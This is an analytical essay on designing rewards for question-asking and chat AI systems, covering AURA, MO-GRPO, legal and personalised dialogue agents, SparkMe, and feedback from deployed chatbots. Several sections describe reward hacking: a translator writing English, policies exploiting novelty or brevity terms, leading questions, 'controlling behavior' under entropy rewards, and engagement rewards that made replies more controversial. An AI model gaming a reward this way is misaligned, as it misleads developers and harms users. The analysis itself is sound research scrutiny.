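In the doctoral dissertation *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being*, which includes the AURA work, Tang (2026) acknowledges that LSDE is a proxy that may encode biases about style, and recommends checking whether the score treats some groups of people differently. Given the ceiling of 0.45, one group to check could be people who habitually write in an impersonal, factual way.

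### When one part of a sum takes over

The same problem appears when developers train large language models on a sum of rewards. A common training method, GRPO, samples several outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that, for large groups, the correlation between one reward and the signal the model learns from is

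(σᵢ² + Xᵢ)/(σσᵢ)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that reward, Xᵢ is the sum of its covariances with the other rewards, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. A reward that varies a lot, or moves together with the others, therefore steers training more.

They tested this by training models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. For a small Llama model, the average readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example from the paper, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese. The sum of the two rewards rose from 1.32 to 1.50, but an AI judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. Two other models also lost accuracy, although the judge still preferred their translations to those they produced before training.

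Ichihara and colleagues address this by rescaling each reward to the same variance before adding them up. With this change, the Llama model kept its accuracy and won 68.8% of comparisons. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, warns against the same technique because rescaling a reward for correct answers gives it no more weight than minor rewards, such as those for avoiding redundancy, so training no longer prioritizes correctness.

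These results are consistent if the right balance depends on the goals. A translator wants both accuracy and readability, so giving them equal influence is a sensible starting point. A survey's sponsor wants information and has little use for emotion or pronouns unless they accompany it, so giving LSDE's four parts equal influence would still be wrong.

Raising the weight on specificity may not be enough either. *GDPO* (2026) reports that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on it regardless of the weights. Giving the easier reward only when the output also meets the harder goal worked better than increasing the harder goal's weight. The response quality index has a similar effect because it multiplies its scores. LSDE adds its scores, so emotion can make up for a complete lack of detail.

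### The reward, the states and the questions

AURA doesn't use the LSDE score itself as the reward. It uses the change from the previous reply:

rₜ = Qₜ − Qₜ₋₁

Some people write long, emotional replies whatever the chatbot asks. If the reward were the score itself, every question put to them would look good. Using the change in score as the reward removes this difference between people.

But it also means a question gets no reward for keeping a good conversation going. Suppose one student's replies score 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and another's score 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8. The rewards for the questions are 0.6, 0 and 0 with the first student, and 0.6, −0.6 and 0.6 with the second. Both add up to 0.6, although the first student gave three good replies and the second gave two. Because each reward is the change from one score to the next, the total is always the last score minus the first, whatever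 the scores in between.

After each reply, AURA puts the conversation into one of five states. A score below 0.3 is low, 0.3 up to 0.6 is medium, and 0.6 or above is high. Low and high are each split into "improving", if the score has risen by more than 0.05, and "stable" otherwise. A score that falls from 0.7 to 0.1 is labelled "low and stable", so a student who has just lost interest gets the same label as one who was never interested.

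It then chooses one of five types of question:

- **Specification** asks for a concrete example.
- **Elaboration** asks the student to explain their reasoning or feelings in more depth.
- **Topic probe** moves to a related subject.
- **Validation** thanks the student or acknowledges the answer, without asking for anything new.
- **Continuation** is a short, open invitation to say more.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes the actual question from the chosen type and the last two or three exchanges.

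AURA chooses a question type using a table with a value for each of the 25 combinations of state and question type. Each value estimates how much that type of question will raise the score in that state. Under the *epsilon-greedy* rule, the system picks one of the five types at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks the type with the highest value for the current state. Tang and Shang recommend ε = 0.30. The random choices let the system try questions that the table undervalues.

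When the student replies, AURA updates the value of the question it has just asked:

new value = old value + 0.3 × (reward − old value)

The value moves 30% of the way towards the latest reward. The formula has no term for later rewards, so a question gets no credit for a good reply two turns later. At the end of the conversation, AURA discards the updated table and starts the next student from the original one. This protects privacy, but it means the system can learn about a student only from that student's own few replies.

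TigerGPT received very few of those replies. Its median conversation had 2.5 exchanges, and 28 of the 96 ended after one. Tang and Shang designed AURA for 10 to 15 exchanges and hope that better questions will keep people talking. Even 15 exchanges are fewer than the 25 values in the table. If real conversations stay as short as TigerGPT's, AURA will base most of its non-random choices on the original table.

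### Starting values that leave out the losses

Tang and Shang calculated the starting values from 371 pairs of consecutive replies in the old data:

starting value = (share of times the score rose) × (average rise when it rose)

For example, TigerGPT had used a topic probe 20 times after a low and stable reply. The score rose 16 of those times, by 0.3815 on average, so the starting value is 0.80 × 0.3815 = 0.305.

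The formula leaves out the times when the score fell. If a type of question raises the score by 0.4 half the time and lowers it by 0.5 the other half, its starting value is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though its average effect is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05. A type that always raises the score by 0.15 would start lower, at 0.15. The formula therefore favours questions with erratic results.

The omission probably does little harm after a low and stable reply, because those replies score 0.071 on average and their scores can barely fall. It could matter much more after a high reply, where the next score can easily drop. The rewards during a conversation do include losses, so the updates move each value towards a different quantity from the one the starting value measured.

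| State | Share of old replies | Type with the highest starting value | Value | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, stable | 46.7% | Continuation | 0.476 | 1 |
| Low, improving | 8.8% | Specification | 0.058 | 15 |
| Medium | 27.8% | Elaboration | 0.073 | 28 |
| High, improving | 12.8% | Elaboration | 0.020 | 14 |
| High, stable | 3.9% | Elaboration | 0.083 | 1 |

In the most common state, a low and stable reply, the highest value comes from a single observation. Someone gave a poor reply, TigerGPT invited them to say more, and the next reply scored 0.476 higher. Because of that one exchange, AURA's first non-random choice in this state is always continuation. Validation has the second-highest value, based on four observations. Specification has a value of 0.288 based on 112 observations, but the selection rule ignores how much evidence supports each value.

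Eight of the 25 combinations never occurred in the old data, and Tang and Shang start these at zero. Every combination that did occur has a value of zero or more. AURA will therefore usually not choose an untried type until the values of the others fall, unless it picks one at random.

The values can also be too close together to mean much. After a medium reply, elaboration starts at 0.073 and specification at 0.071. If AURA asks for elaboration and the score goes up by 0.06, elaboration's new value is 0.073 + 0.3 × (0.06 − 0.073) = 0.069. Elaboration now ranks below specification, even though it raised the score and AURA hasn't yet tried specification on this student.

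### The evaluation

Tang and Shang tested AURA on four simulated students played by GPT-4o-mini: a biology senior, a psychology junior, a computer science sophomore and an English senior. Each student had five conversations with each of four systems, for 80 in all. Three systems were versions of AURA with different amounts of random choice. The fourth, the baseline, picked question types at random in the same proportions as TigerGPT. Tang and Shang measured success with the LSDE score, which is also the score AURA trains on.

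| System | First reply | Last reply | Change | Average of all replies | p-value for change against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.471 | 0.465 | −0.006 | 0.513 | |
| ε = 0.15 | 0.451 | 0.538 | +0.087 | 0.535 | 0.078 |
| ε = 0.30 | 0.512 | 0.582 | +0.070 | 0.553 | 0.044 |
| ε falling from 0.40 to 0.05 | 0.483 | 0.517 | +0.034 | 0.525 | 0.345 |

In the main result, the version with ε = 0.30 improved by 0.076 more than the baseline between the first and last replies. Its last replies also scored 0.117 higher than the baseline's (0.582 against 0.465, p = 0.005). Each first-reply score is the last-reply score minus the change.

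The evidence for the 0.076 improvement is weak. Tang and Shang compared three versions with the baseline but did not correct for making three comparisons. A simple correction would require a p-value below 0.05/3, or about 0.017, and the reported value is 0.044. The 20 conversations per system also come from only four characters, so they provide little evidence of how results would vary across a student body. The table doesn't show that ε = 0.30 is the best setting either, because the version with ε = 0.15 improved slightly more, though its results were more variable.

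The p-value of 0.005 for the last reply would pass the stricter test, but that comparison includes a lead that the version with ε = 0.30 had from the start. It was already 0.041 ahead on the first reply, before it had learned anything about the student. Its average lead over the whole conversation was 0.040, no bigger than its initial lead.

Tang and Shang also give the changes within exchanges 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15, which add up to 0.089 for the baseline and 0.080 for the version with ε = 0.30. If all the figures cover the same conversations, AURA's whole advantage arose between these blocks, in the steps from exchange 5 to 6 and from 10 to 11. Nothing in the design explains why learning would show up only there, so the advantage looks more like noise in the scores of single replies.

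The abstract of Tang's dissertation overstates the result. It reports a gain of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.044, but the 0.12 is the gap between the last replies, and the p-value is for the 0.076.

The simulated students are another reason for caution. With roughly the same mix of questions, their replies to the baseline averaged 0.513, while real people's replies to TigerGPT averaged 0.328. Nearly half of the real replies scored below 0.2, and many were a word or two long. AURA is meant to draw out people who reply like that, but the simulation probably included few of them. Tang and Shang say that studies with human participants still have to confirm the results.

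Even a clear improvement would have shown only that the policy raised its own reward, which the translation model that drifted into English also did. Ichihara and colleagues avoided this problem by using a judgement that played no part in training as their main result. The AURA evaluation has no such measure, and it doesn't report the four parts of LSDE separately. Tang claims in the abstract that AURA makes replies more specific, but the supporting results are composite scores, which could have risen through emotion, pronouns and length alone.

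### Fatigue, rapport or the weights

The mix of questions changed much more than the score did:

| Question type | Baseline | AURA with ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 58.5% | 22.2% |
| Elaboration | 27.4% | 48.1% |
| Topic probe | 12.9% | 13.0% |
| Validation | 0.8% | 7.9% |
| Continuation | 0.4% | 8.8% |

Tang and Shang interpret this as AURA discovering better ways to interview people. They think constant requests for concrete examples tire respondents, and that acknowledging what respondents have said builds rapport, which leads them to open up more. This agrees with theories of communication, and a little evidence from real users supports part of it. Tang reports that some of the 17 students who wrote reviews of TigerGPT wanted fewer repetitive phrases and a more flexible conversation.

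Another possible explanation is that the score's weights favour elaboration questions over specification questions. AURA tells GPT-4o-mini to ask for "specific examples with contextual details" in a specification question, and to ask about reasoning or feelings in an elaboration question. Details can earn at most 0.25, while a long, personal, emotional answer can earn 0.75. A policy that simply followed the weights would ask fewer questions about what happened and more about how students feel, even if students never got tired and rapport made no difference.

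Tiredness also fits badly as an explanation in this experiment, because a language model playing a student doesn't get tired, though it may imitate someone who does. Asking for concrete detail also worked well with real people, both in the NORC experiment and in Jacobsen and colleagues' study.

Much of the change may not come from learning. Random choice can explain most of the rise in validation, although Tang and Shang rule it out as an explanation. With ε = 0.30 and five types of question, random choice alone would make 6% of questions validation, and the actual share was 7.9%. With ε = 0.15, the expected share is 3%, and the actual share was 2.9%. When ε fell from 0.40 to 0.05, the expected share is about 4.3%, and the actual share was 3.8%. Chance could easily produce differences of this size in a few hundred questions. The baseline used validation so rarely that almost any amount of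 random choice would have looked like a large increase.

The starting table probably explains much of the rest. Elaboration has the highest starting value in three of the five states, and Tang and Shang attribute its rise to the table. Continuation was more common than it would be under random choice in all three versions of AURA, which fits its top starting value in the low and stable state. The weights may still be the underlying cause, because the starting values come from LSDE scores. If so, the weights shaped the policy before the simulated conversations began.

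To find out how much AURA learns during a conversation, Tang and Shang could run it with the same starting table and the same random choices but with the updates switched off. If the question mix and the scores stayed the same, the learning would have contributed nothing. Other data would help to separate their explanation from the one based on the weights:

| Data | If fatigue and rapport explain the change | If the weights explain it |
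|---|---|---|
| Replies to the first, second and third request for an example in a row | They get worse each time | They stay about as good |
| The four parts of the score, reported separately | Specificity rises with the others | Length, pronouns and emotion rise, but specificity doesn't |
| A new policy, with starting values recalculated after most of the weight moves from emotion to specificity | It still avoids repeated requests for examples | It asks for examples much more often |
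| Ratings by people who know the survey's purpose but not which system asked the questions | AURA's replies are more informative | AURA's replies are no more informative |

Keeping the separate scores would take almost no extra work, because AURA already calculates all four parts after every reply. *What Broke & Why* recommends recording each part of a combined reward so that developers can see which one a model is exploiting when the total goes up.

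The ratings should come from real respondents, assigned at random to AURA or the baseline. Barari and colleagues have shown this is practical in a web survey. An AURA experiment would also have to count the people who leave early. If half the respondents stop after two or three replies, as happened with TigerGPT, a comparison of fifteenth replies would include only the most patient students.

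## Other ways to reward a system for what its questions bring out

AURA's score doesn't take into account what the university wants to find out, so it works the same way for a survey about advising as for one about car parks. Other designers have tied the reward more closely to a purpose by comparing each reply with a known conclusion, earlier replies, the facts about a particular user, or a list of topics the interview should cover.

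### Questioning an attorney

*Dual Hierarchical Dialogue Policy Learning for Legal Inquisitive Conversational Agents* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that asks questions in the style of US Supreme Court justices, who interrupt attorneys during oral argument to test their cases. The data are transcripts of 1,608 cases from 1955 to 2023.

A small neural network assesses each of the attorney's answers, for example as ambiguous, repetitive or weak. A second network picks the next move from a three-level list, such as a question, then a probing question, then a challenge to an assumption. A language model then puts that move into words.

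The reward for a question depends on the attorney's reply to it and has three terms:

- **Relevance** is the greatest similarity between the reply and any part of the Court's conclusion in the case. A language model rates the similarity on a scale that ends at 5.
- **Novelty** is N/(V(1 − ((V − 1)/V)ⁿ)). Here N is the number of words in the reply that nobody has used earlier in the argument, n is the reply's length, and V is the number of different words used so far. The denominator is the number of different words to expect in n random draws from that vocabulary. With V = 1,000 and n = 46 it is about 45, so the term is close to the share of words that are new.
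- **Brevity** is −log n.

The weights are 0.2 for relevance, 0.7 for novelty and 0.1 for brevity. The table shows the reward each of three replies would get if the terms are summed as published, using natural logarithms and assumed similarity ratings. The average turn in the transcripts has 46 words.

| Attorney's reply | Relevance | Novelty | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", for the tenth time (similarity 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
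| "Correct", for the first time (similarity 1) | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 46 words, 9 of them new (similarity 4) | 0.80 | 0.14 | −0.38 | 0.56 |

The full answer scores lower than a single word that nobody has used before, unless relevance makes up the difference. Novelty is the share of a reply's words that are new, so a very short reply can easily reach the maximum, and the brevity term also favours short replies. Relevance has a small weight, but it can still add a whole point because its scale runs to 5.

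Lin and colleagues trained the system only on what attorneys had said to real justices, so it never questioned anyone during training. They also added a penalty for departing from the moves the justices made. Both choices make it hard for the system to drift into asking endless yes-or-no questions, but they also mean the experiment gives little evidence of how well this reward would work under heavier optimisation.

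SaulLM-7B, a language model trained on legal text, graded the system's questions from 1 to 5 for judicial style, progress, relevance to the outcome and skill at probing for new information. The system averaged 4.34, compared with 4.15 for the best competitor. Its lead was larger on probing, at 4.47 against 4.22. Student raters gave it an average of 4.37, compared with 3.5 for questions that SaulLM-7B wrote itself. (The paper's text gives the students' average as 4.53, but in the results table that is the score for progress alone.)

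The AI judge and the students disagreed about the brevity term. Leaving it out of training lowered the AI judge's average score by 0.03, less than any other omission, and lowered the students' average by 0.45, more than any other. The paper gives no margin of error for either figure, so it is hard to know which to believe. More importantly, both sets of graders scored the questions, not what the questions brought out. Lin and colleagues also ran simulated arguments of up to ten rounds, in which their system covered more of the original topics than its competitors did. But a language model played the attorney, and the coverage score is a sum over every topic the system raises, so raising more topics tends to increase it.

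A policy could exploit the relevance term by asking leading questions, because an attorney who agrees and repeats the conclusion already in the question will score well. The list of moves includes leading the attorney towards a particular conclusion and pressing for a rash response. Justices have good reasons to do this, because they are testing an argument and the attorney is there to resist. A student under the same pressure might simply agree and repeat the university's own opinion.

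The relevance term also depends on a conclusion that exists only once the Court has decided. This is fine for training on old cases, but it defines "relevant" as "similar to the ruling", so a strong point that the Court ignored would earn little.

### When a short reply is better

AURA adds points for length, while Lin and colleagues subtract them, and both choices can make sense. If a reply of n words is worth B(n) to the person asking, and each word takes time and attention worth c, the net value is B(n) − cn. This is highest at the length where one more word adds exactly c to B(n). Rewarding extra words helps if replies are usually shorter than that, and penalising them helps if replies are usually longer.

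Students tend to write too little. Their replies to TigerGPT were mostly brief, and reading another ten words would take the university almost no effort. Attorneys, by contrast, are practised speakers with a client to protect. Their time for argument is limited, and a justice often wants to settle one point before moving on. In one exchange that Lin and colleagues print, a justice asks whether police with probable cause can search a car, and then whether they can do so even if the driver has a licence. The attorney answers "Yes" both times, which establishes two premises that a longer reply might have blurred.

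Neither length term captures the best reply length, though. AURA's levels off at 29 words, whatever the question. For non-empty replies, the brevity term, −log n, is highest at one word, where it equals zero, and falls as the reply gets longer. An empty reply from the attorney would earn an infinite reward, so the program needs a special rule for it. Going from one word to two lowers the score as much as going from 50 to 100. A policy trained on brevity alone would therefore learn to ask questions that people can answer in one word, whether or not anybody needed the answer.

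Whether the score should reward or penalise long replies can change even within one interview. An interviewer wants a long reply to "What happened when you tried to register?" and a short one to "Was that in October?" Lin and colleagues expect designers in other fields to replace the brevity term, and for journalism they suggest rewarding specificity and evidence instead.

### Answers that add new words

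Novelty has a longer history as a reward than the legal system might suggest. Qi, Zhang and Manning (2020), in *Stay Hungry, Stay Focused*, trained a questioner that knows only the topic and the conversation so far. A separate question-answering model replies from a passage the questioner can't see. They score each answer a against every earlier answer aₖ:

I(a) = 1 − maxₖ Prec(a, aₖ)

Prec is the share of the new answer's words that also appear in the earlier one. If a student first says, "My advisor cancelled three meetings", and then says, "My advisor cancelled three meetings in October", five of the seven words are repeated, so the score is 1 − 5/7, or about 0.29. But if the student's second answer is "The person assigned to me kept calling things off", the score is 1, although the reply adds nothing. An answer that combines half of one earlier answer with half of another would score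 about 0.5, because the formula compares it with only one earlier answer at a time.

Qi and colleagues point out that a system could exploit the measure by repeatedly asking something vague, such as "What else do you know?" They therefore gave half the weight to a second score for the question itself, which is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the question is the one a person really asked next. The classifier's training examples of bad questions were very common questions and questions from elsewhere in the same conversation, so it gives low scores to vague questions and abrupt changes of subject.

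Training raised both scores on new conversations:

| Source of the questions | Informativeness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.664 | 0.779 |
| Model after this training | 0.752 | 0.835 |
| People | 0.635 | 0.821 |

Two doctoral students then compared questions from 200 turns without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the trained model's questions to the untrained model's in 29% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 18.5%, with ties in the rest. The reward had therefore brought some improvement, and it was a fair guide to which model was better. But it was a poor guide to whether the trained model had overtaken people. The model beat people on both automatic scores, yet the students preferred the people's questions by 56% to 17.75%. Even on informativeness alone, they favoured people by 19.75% to 8.75%.

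Part of the mismatch comes from questions that the hidden passage can't answer, which made up about 16% of the people's questions. These earn zero when the answering model replies "cannot answer", but the model sometimes answers them anyway. In one conversation about the singer Alison Moyet's career in the 1990s, it answered a question about her first album, which the passage was unlikely to cover, and the question received a high informativeness score. A policy could raise its reward by asking more questions that the model answers confidently but wrongly.

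No live person answered a question in this study. With live people, the measure would compare a reply only with that person's earlier replies, so the system would get as much reward when a forty-first student complained about the same advisor as when the first did.

### Learning who the user is

Another approach scores what the system has learned and ignores the wording of the reply. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, assume that each user belongs to a hidden type, such as a student who learns best from stories. A second model reads the conversation and assigns a probability to each type. These probabilities are the system's belief, b, and the reward for a turn is

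r = R + γφ(b′) − φ(b)

R is the ordinary reward, which usually arrives only at the end of the conversation. The belief is b before the turn and b′ after the user has replied, γ is the discount factor, and φ measures how good a belief is. The bonus is positive when the turn improves the belief enough to outweigh the discount.

The choice of φ greatly affects the bonus. Suppose there are two types of student, those who prefer stories and those who prefer hands-on practice, and the system starts at 50% for each. The student prefers stories. The table gives the bonus, with γ = 1, when the system becomes 90% sure of the right type and when it becomes 90% sure of the wrong one.

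| φ | 90% sure of stories | 90% sure of hands-on practice |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true type | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Log₂ of that probability | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Negative entropy, Σ b log₂ b | +0.53 | +0.53 |

Entropy measures only how certain the belief is, so a system gets the same reward whether it is confidently right or confidently wrong. In a simulated teaching task, for example, policies trained on entropy did well with one type of student and badly with the other, and a teacher kept insisting on hands-on work after the student had asked for stories. Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". The policy could raise its reward by making every student look like the same type.

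Rewards based on the true type avoided this problem. In the teaching task, they all improved personalisation, as judged by Google's Gemini model, and the version using changes in the log probability also produced better conversations than ordinary training. In a second task, the system had to ask about a person's life and then recommend the right exercise plan. It succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the final result alone, and 87.5% with the curiosity bonus.

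The bonus depends on the change in belief, much as AURA's reward depends on the change in score. But AURA's score describes only the latest reply, while a belief can include everything the system has learned so far, so asking the same thing again should add no bonus. When Wan and colleagues instead rewarded the level of the belief at every turn, the policy prolonged its conversations.

They also cite a theorem that adding a bonus of this form leaves the best policy unchanged, but this may not hold in short conversations. After T turns, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀφ(b_T) − φ(b₀), where b₀ is the first belief and b_T the last. The first term approaches zero in an endless conversation, but in one that stops after ten turns it still depends on what the policy did, unless the designer sets the final φ to zero.

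This reward requires a list of user types, and the versions that worked best in teaching also require the true type of every user in training. Wan and colleagues could supply both because language models played all the users. With real people, intrusive questions would be a worry. The exercise adviser benefits from knowing about age, personality and injuries, and the bonus includes no penalty for asking. If a question about somebody's health separates the types faster than one about their habits, the policy will learn to ask about health.

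### Covering a topic guide

Researchers who run semi-structured interviews bring a guide to the topics they want to cover, and follow up anything unexpected. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, turn this practice into a formula for the utility of a whole interview:

U = αC − βL + γE

C adds up how fully, from 0 to 1, the interview covers each subtopic in the guide. E does the same for relevant subtopics that the interviewee brought up but the guide left out. L is the penalty for asking questions, and γ here is a weight.

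The test interviews were about AI at work, with 10 topics and 48 subtopics. The first ten questions carry no penalty, and each later one adds a penalty of 1 before weighting. The weights are α = 1/48, β = 1/72 and γ = 1/24, so a later question offsets its penalty if it covers two-thirds of a planned subtopic or one-third of an unplanned one. The formula penalises extra questions but not long replies, which makes it a third way to treat length.

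SparkMe uses this formula to plan during the interview, not for training. Every two turns, a language model writes three possible continuations, looking up to three questions ahead, and the system favours the one with the highest expected gain. Anugraha and colleagues suggest training on the formula once simulated users become more realistic. Choosing among three continuations is much weaker optimisation than training, so SparkMe's results can't show that the formula would be safe as a reward.

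In interviews with 200 simulated workers, SparkMe covered 97.7% of the guide on average, compared with 93.0% for the best competitor, and its utility peaked at 1.017, compared with 0.882. With a different language model, it still had the highest utility, but three competitors covered slightly more of the guide.

Seventy real workers from seven professions also tested the system, half talking to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk, an interviewing system in which one language model supervises another. Workers rated SparkMe higher for coverage (4.37 out of 5, compared with 3.14), depth (4.06 and 3.09) and adapting to what they said (4.09 and 3.49). They found the two systems about equally comfortable to talk to. This is the best evidence from real people for any of these designs, although nobody compared SparkMe with an expert human interviewer.

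The evidence on unexpected themes is weaker. An automatic procedure found none in MimiTalk's interviews, so workers in the same profession had nothing to rate, and the results table gives MimiTalk the minimum score of 1.00 on every measure of the themes' value. The tiny p-values for those comparisons reflect the procedure more than the workers' opinions. The workers rated SparkMe's themes 4.14 for relevance but only 2.62 for surprise. Surprise is the closest of these ratings to informativeness, though a researcher from outside the profession might have been more surprised.

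A policy trained on this formula could also suggest the themes it is supposed to discover, since an unplanned subtopic gets twice the reward of a planned one. In one simulated interview, SparkMe asked a legal worker to think of AI as a "stress test" for their own reasoning, and the worker began their reply by saying that they treated it as a deliberate stress test. It is hard to tell how much of that theme came from the interviewee.

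Five specialists in qualitative or user research read 20 of the real interviews. They rated SparkMe higher than MimiTalk for responsiveness and probing, but noted that it sometimes asked wordy, heavily framed questions. They scored SparkMe 3.75 and MimiTalk 4.20 for letting participants give their own account, but this difference was not statistically significant. A separate automatic check found very few strongly leading questions from either system.

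### What a designer needs in advance

| Design | Needed in advance | Who answered the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The Court's conclusion in each training case | Real attorneys in old transcripts, and a simulated attorney in tests |
| Qi and colleagues | A text that contains the answers | A question-answering model |
| Wan and colleagues | A list of user types, and usually each training user's true type | Simulated users |
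| Anugraha and colleagues | A topic guide | 200 simulated workers and 70 real ones |

A reward based on a known conclusion or a true type suits work that people repeat many times and that eventually has an outcome, such as taking a patient's history before a diagnosis. Lin and colleagues suggest adapting their reward to medical interviews by replacing the Court's conclusion with the interview's main findings. An exploratory survey has no such answer to compare with, because the university runs it to find out what its students will say.

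A topic guide is much less work for the designer. An advising office's guide could list what went wrong, when it happened, what it led to and what would have helped. The student's eleven-word answer about an advisor who cancelled three meetings in October covers the first three points, while the heartfelt answer about how much advising matters covers none.

The guide would still need updating as the same complaints came in. Anugraha and colleagues suggest adding themes that recur across interviews to the next version. Under their weights, adding a theme would cut its value from 1/24 to roughly 1/48.

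## Using users' reactions in deployed chat as the reward

All of these designs need something prepared in advance, even if only a topic guide. A company that already runs a chatbot has a cheaper source of rewards in its logs, which record how users react to the answers. The company doesn't have to hire annotators, and the people reacting are the ones the chatbot is supposed to help. Unlike a survey reply, a reaction matters only as evidence about the answer before it.

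### Turning a log into labels

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, compared several ways of extracting a reward from a log. They used conversations that the public had with BlenderBot, Meta's social chatbot, between August 2022 and January 2023. The log holds 3.1 million messages from the chatbot and as many from users. Each label is 1 or 0 and depends on what the user did after one chatbot message:

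- **Replied** is 1 if the user wrote anything at all.
- **Length** is 1 if the user's next message had at least a set number of words, either 5 or 20.
- **Positive sentiment** is 1 if a program trained on tweets rated the next message positive and it had at least five words. A looser version also accepted neutral messages.
- **Joy** is 1 if an emotion classifier rated the next message joyful and it had at least five words.

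A chatbot has to choose its message before the user reacts, so it can't use these labels directly. Pang and colleagues therefore trained a classifier for each label. Each classifier takes the conversation so far and a proposed message, and estimates how likely its label is to be 1. That estimate can serve as a reward.

The labels can disagree even about simple cases. Suppose a university's chatbot tells a student when registration closes:

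| What the student does next | Did the answer help? | Replied | 20 words or more | Positive, 5 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers and closes the window | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Thanks, that's all I needed." | Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "No, that is the undergraduate deadline again. I have now asked three times for the graduate one, and the office closes in an hour." | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 20-word label marks the one unhelpful answer as good and both helpful answers as bad. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a long reply from the user may be a tirade against what the chatbot just said.

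Complaints are also much more common than praise. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% were retries with feedback, in which the user corrected, clarified or refined an earlier request, and only 1.25% were praise. After the fifth turn, 83% were retries with feedback. These retries averaged 272 characters, or roughly 50 words, so a typical one would easily pass the 20-word test.

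Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, sorted 10,000 follow-up messages from the same collection more strictly and found that 82% gave no clear verdict, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. But WildChat's users mostly wanted help with a task, while many of BlenderBot's users came to chat, so a long reply from the user is a better sign of quality in small talk than in a request for help.

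### What each label encouraged

For each test conversation, Pang and colleagues generated 20 candidate replies and chose the one a classifier scored highest. Five crowdworkers then compared each chosen reply with BlenderBot's ordinary reply. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its answers matched the researchers' over 90% of the time. In the table, the lead is the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost.

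| Label used to choose the reply | Lead over BlenderBot | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| Replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| 20 words or more | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| 5 words or more | +5.0 | 19.0% | 9.5% | 56.0% |
| Positive or neutral, 5 words or more | +8.5 | 13.0% | 6.0% | 60.0% |
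| Positive, 5 words or more | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joy, 5 words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

Choosing replies that a classifier predicted would keep the user talking made the chatbot more controversial and no better liked. The classifier's average estimated probability that the user would reply rose from 0.957 to 0.999. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial messages may provoke people into replying again.

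The 20-word label did best with the crowdworkers, even though it can reward a tirade. The joy label came second and halved controversial replies. A crude label can therefore improve a chatbot, at least when it is used only to choose among 20 drafts. Pang and colleagues did not use the classifiers for reinforcement learning, and they warn that doing so may require protection against reward hacking.

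Each row covers only 200 replies, so the figures are imprecise. The rise in unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5% means 25 replies instead of 18, a difference chance could easily produce. The rise in controversial replies from 34 to 49 is borderline, and the fall to 17 under the joy label is harder to attribute to chance. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons only for labels that had done well in the first, which slightly inflates those labels' results.

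Part of the improvement may come simply from choosing among drafts. When Pang and colleagues picked the draft to which BlenderBot assigned the highest probability, it led the ordinary reply by 3 points and sought information 43% of the time. Drafts chosen with the 20-word label led these drafts by 7.5 points in a direct comparison.

### Love reactions at Meta

Meta later tried the Love reaction, a heart that users of its Meta AI chatbot can give by pressing and holding a message, which is much harder to mistake for a complaint. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose it partly because users who gave it more often were more likely to return. If a new user's share of loved messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of that user being active in the second week were 8% higher. For a thumbs up, the increase was 5%. This doesn't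 show that lovable messages make people return, since somebody who already likes the chatbot may both press the heart and come back.

Only about 0.1% of messages receive a Love reaction. Han and colleagues collected a million examples, raised the share with a Love reaction to 10%, and trained a small Llama model to estimate the chance that a message would get one. The model's average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot.

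They then trained a larger Llama model on three rewards at once: helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, safety, with a weight of 0.3, and Love, whose weight varied between versions. Models trained on annotators' preferences scored helpfulness and safety. Real users sent each version at least a million prompts.

| | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | | +9.7% | +28% |
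| Predicted Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages because the starting rate is so low, but it is clearly more than chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19% and the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many.

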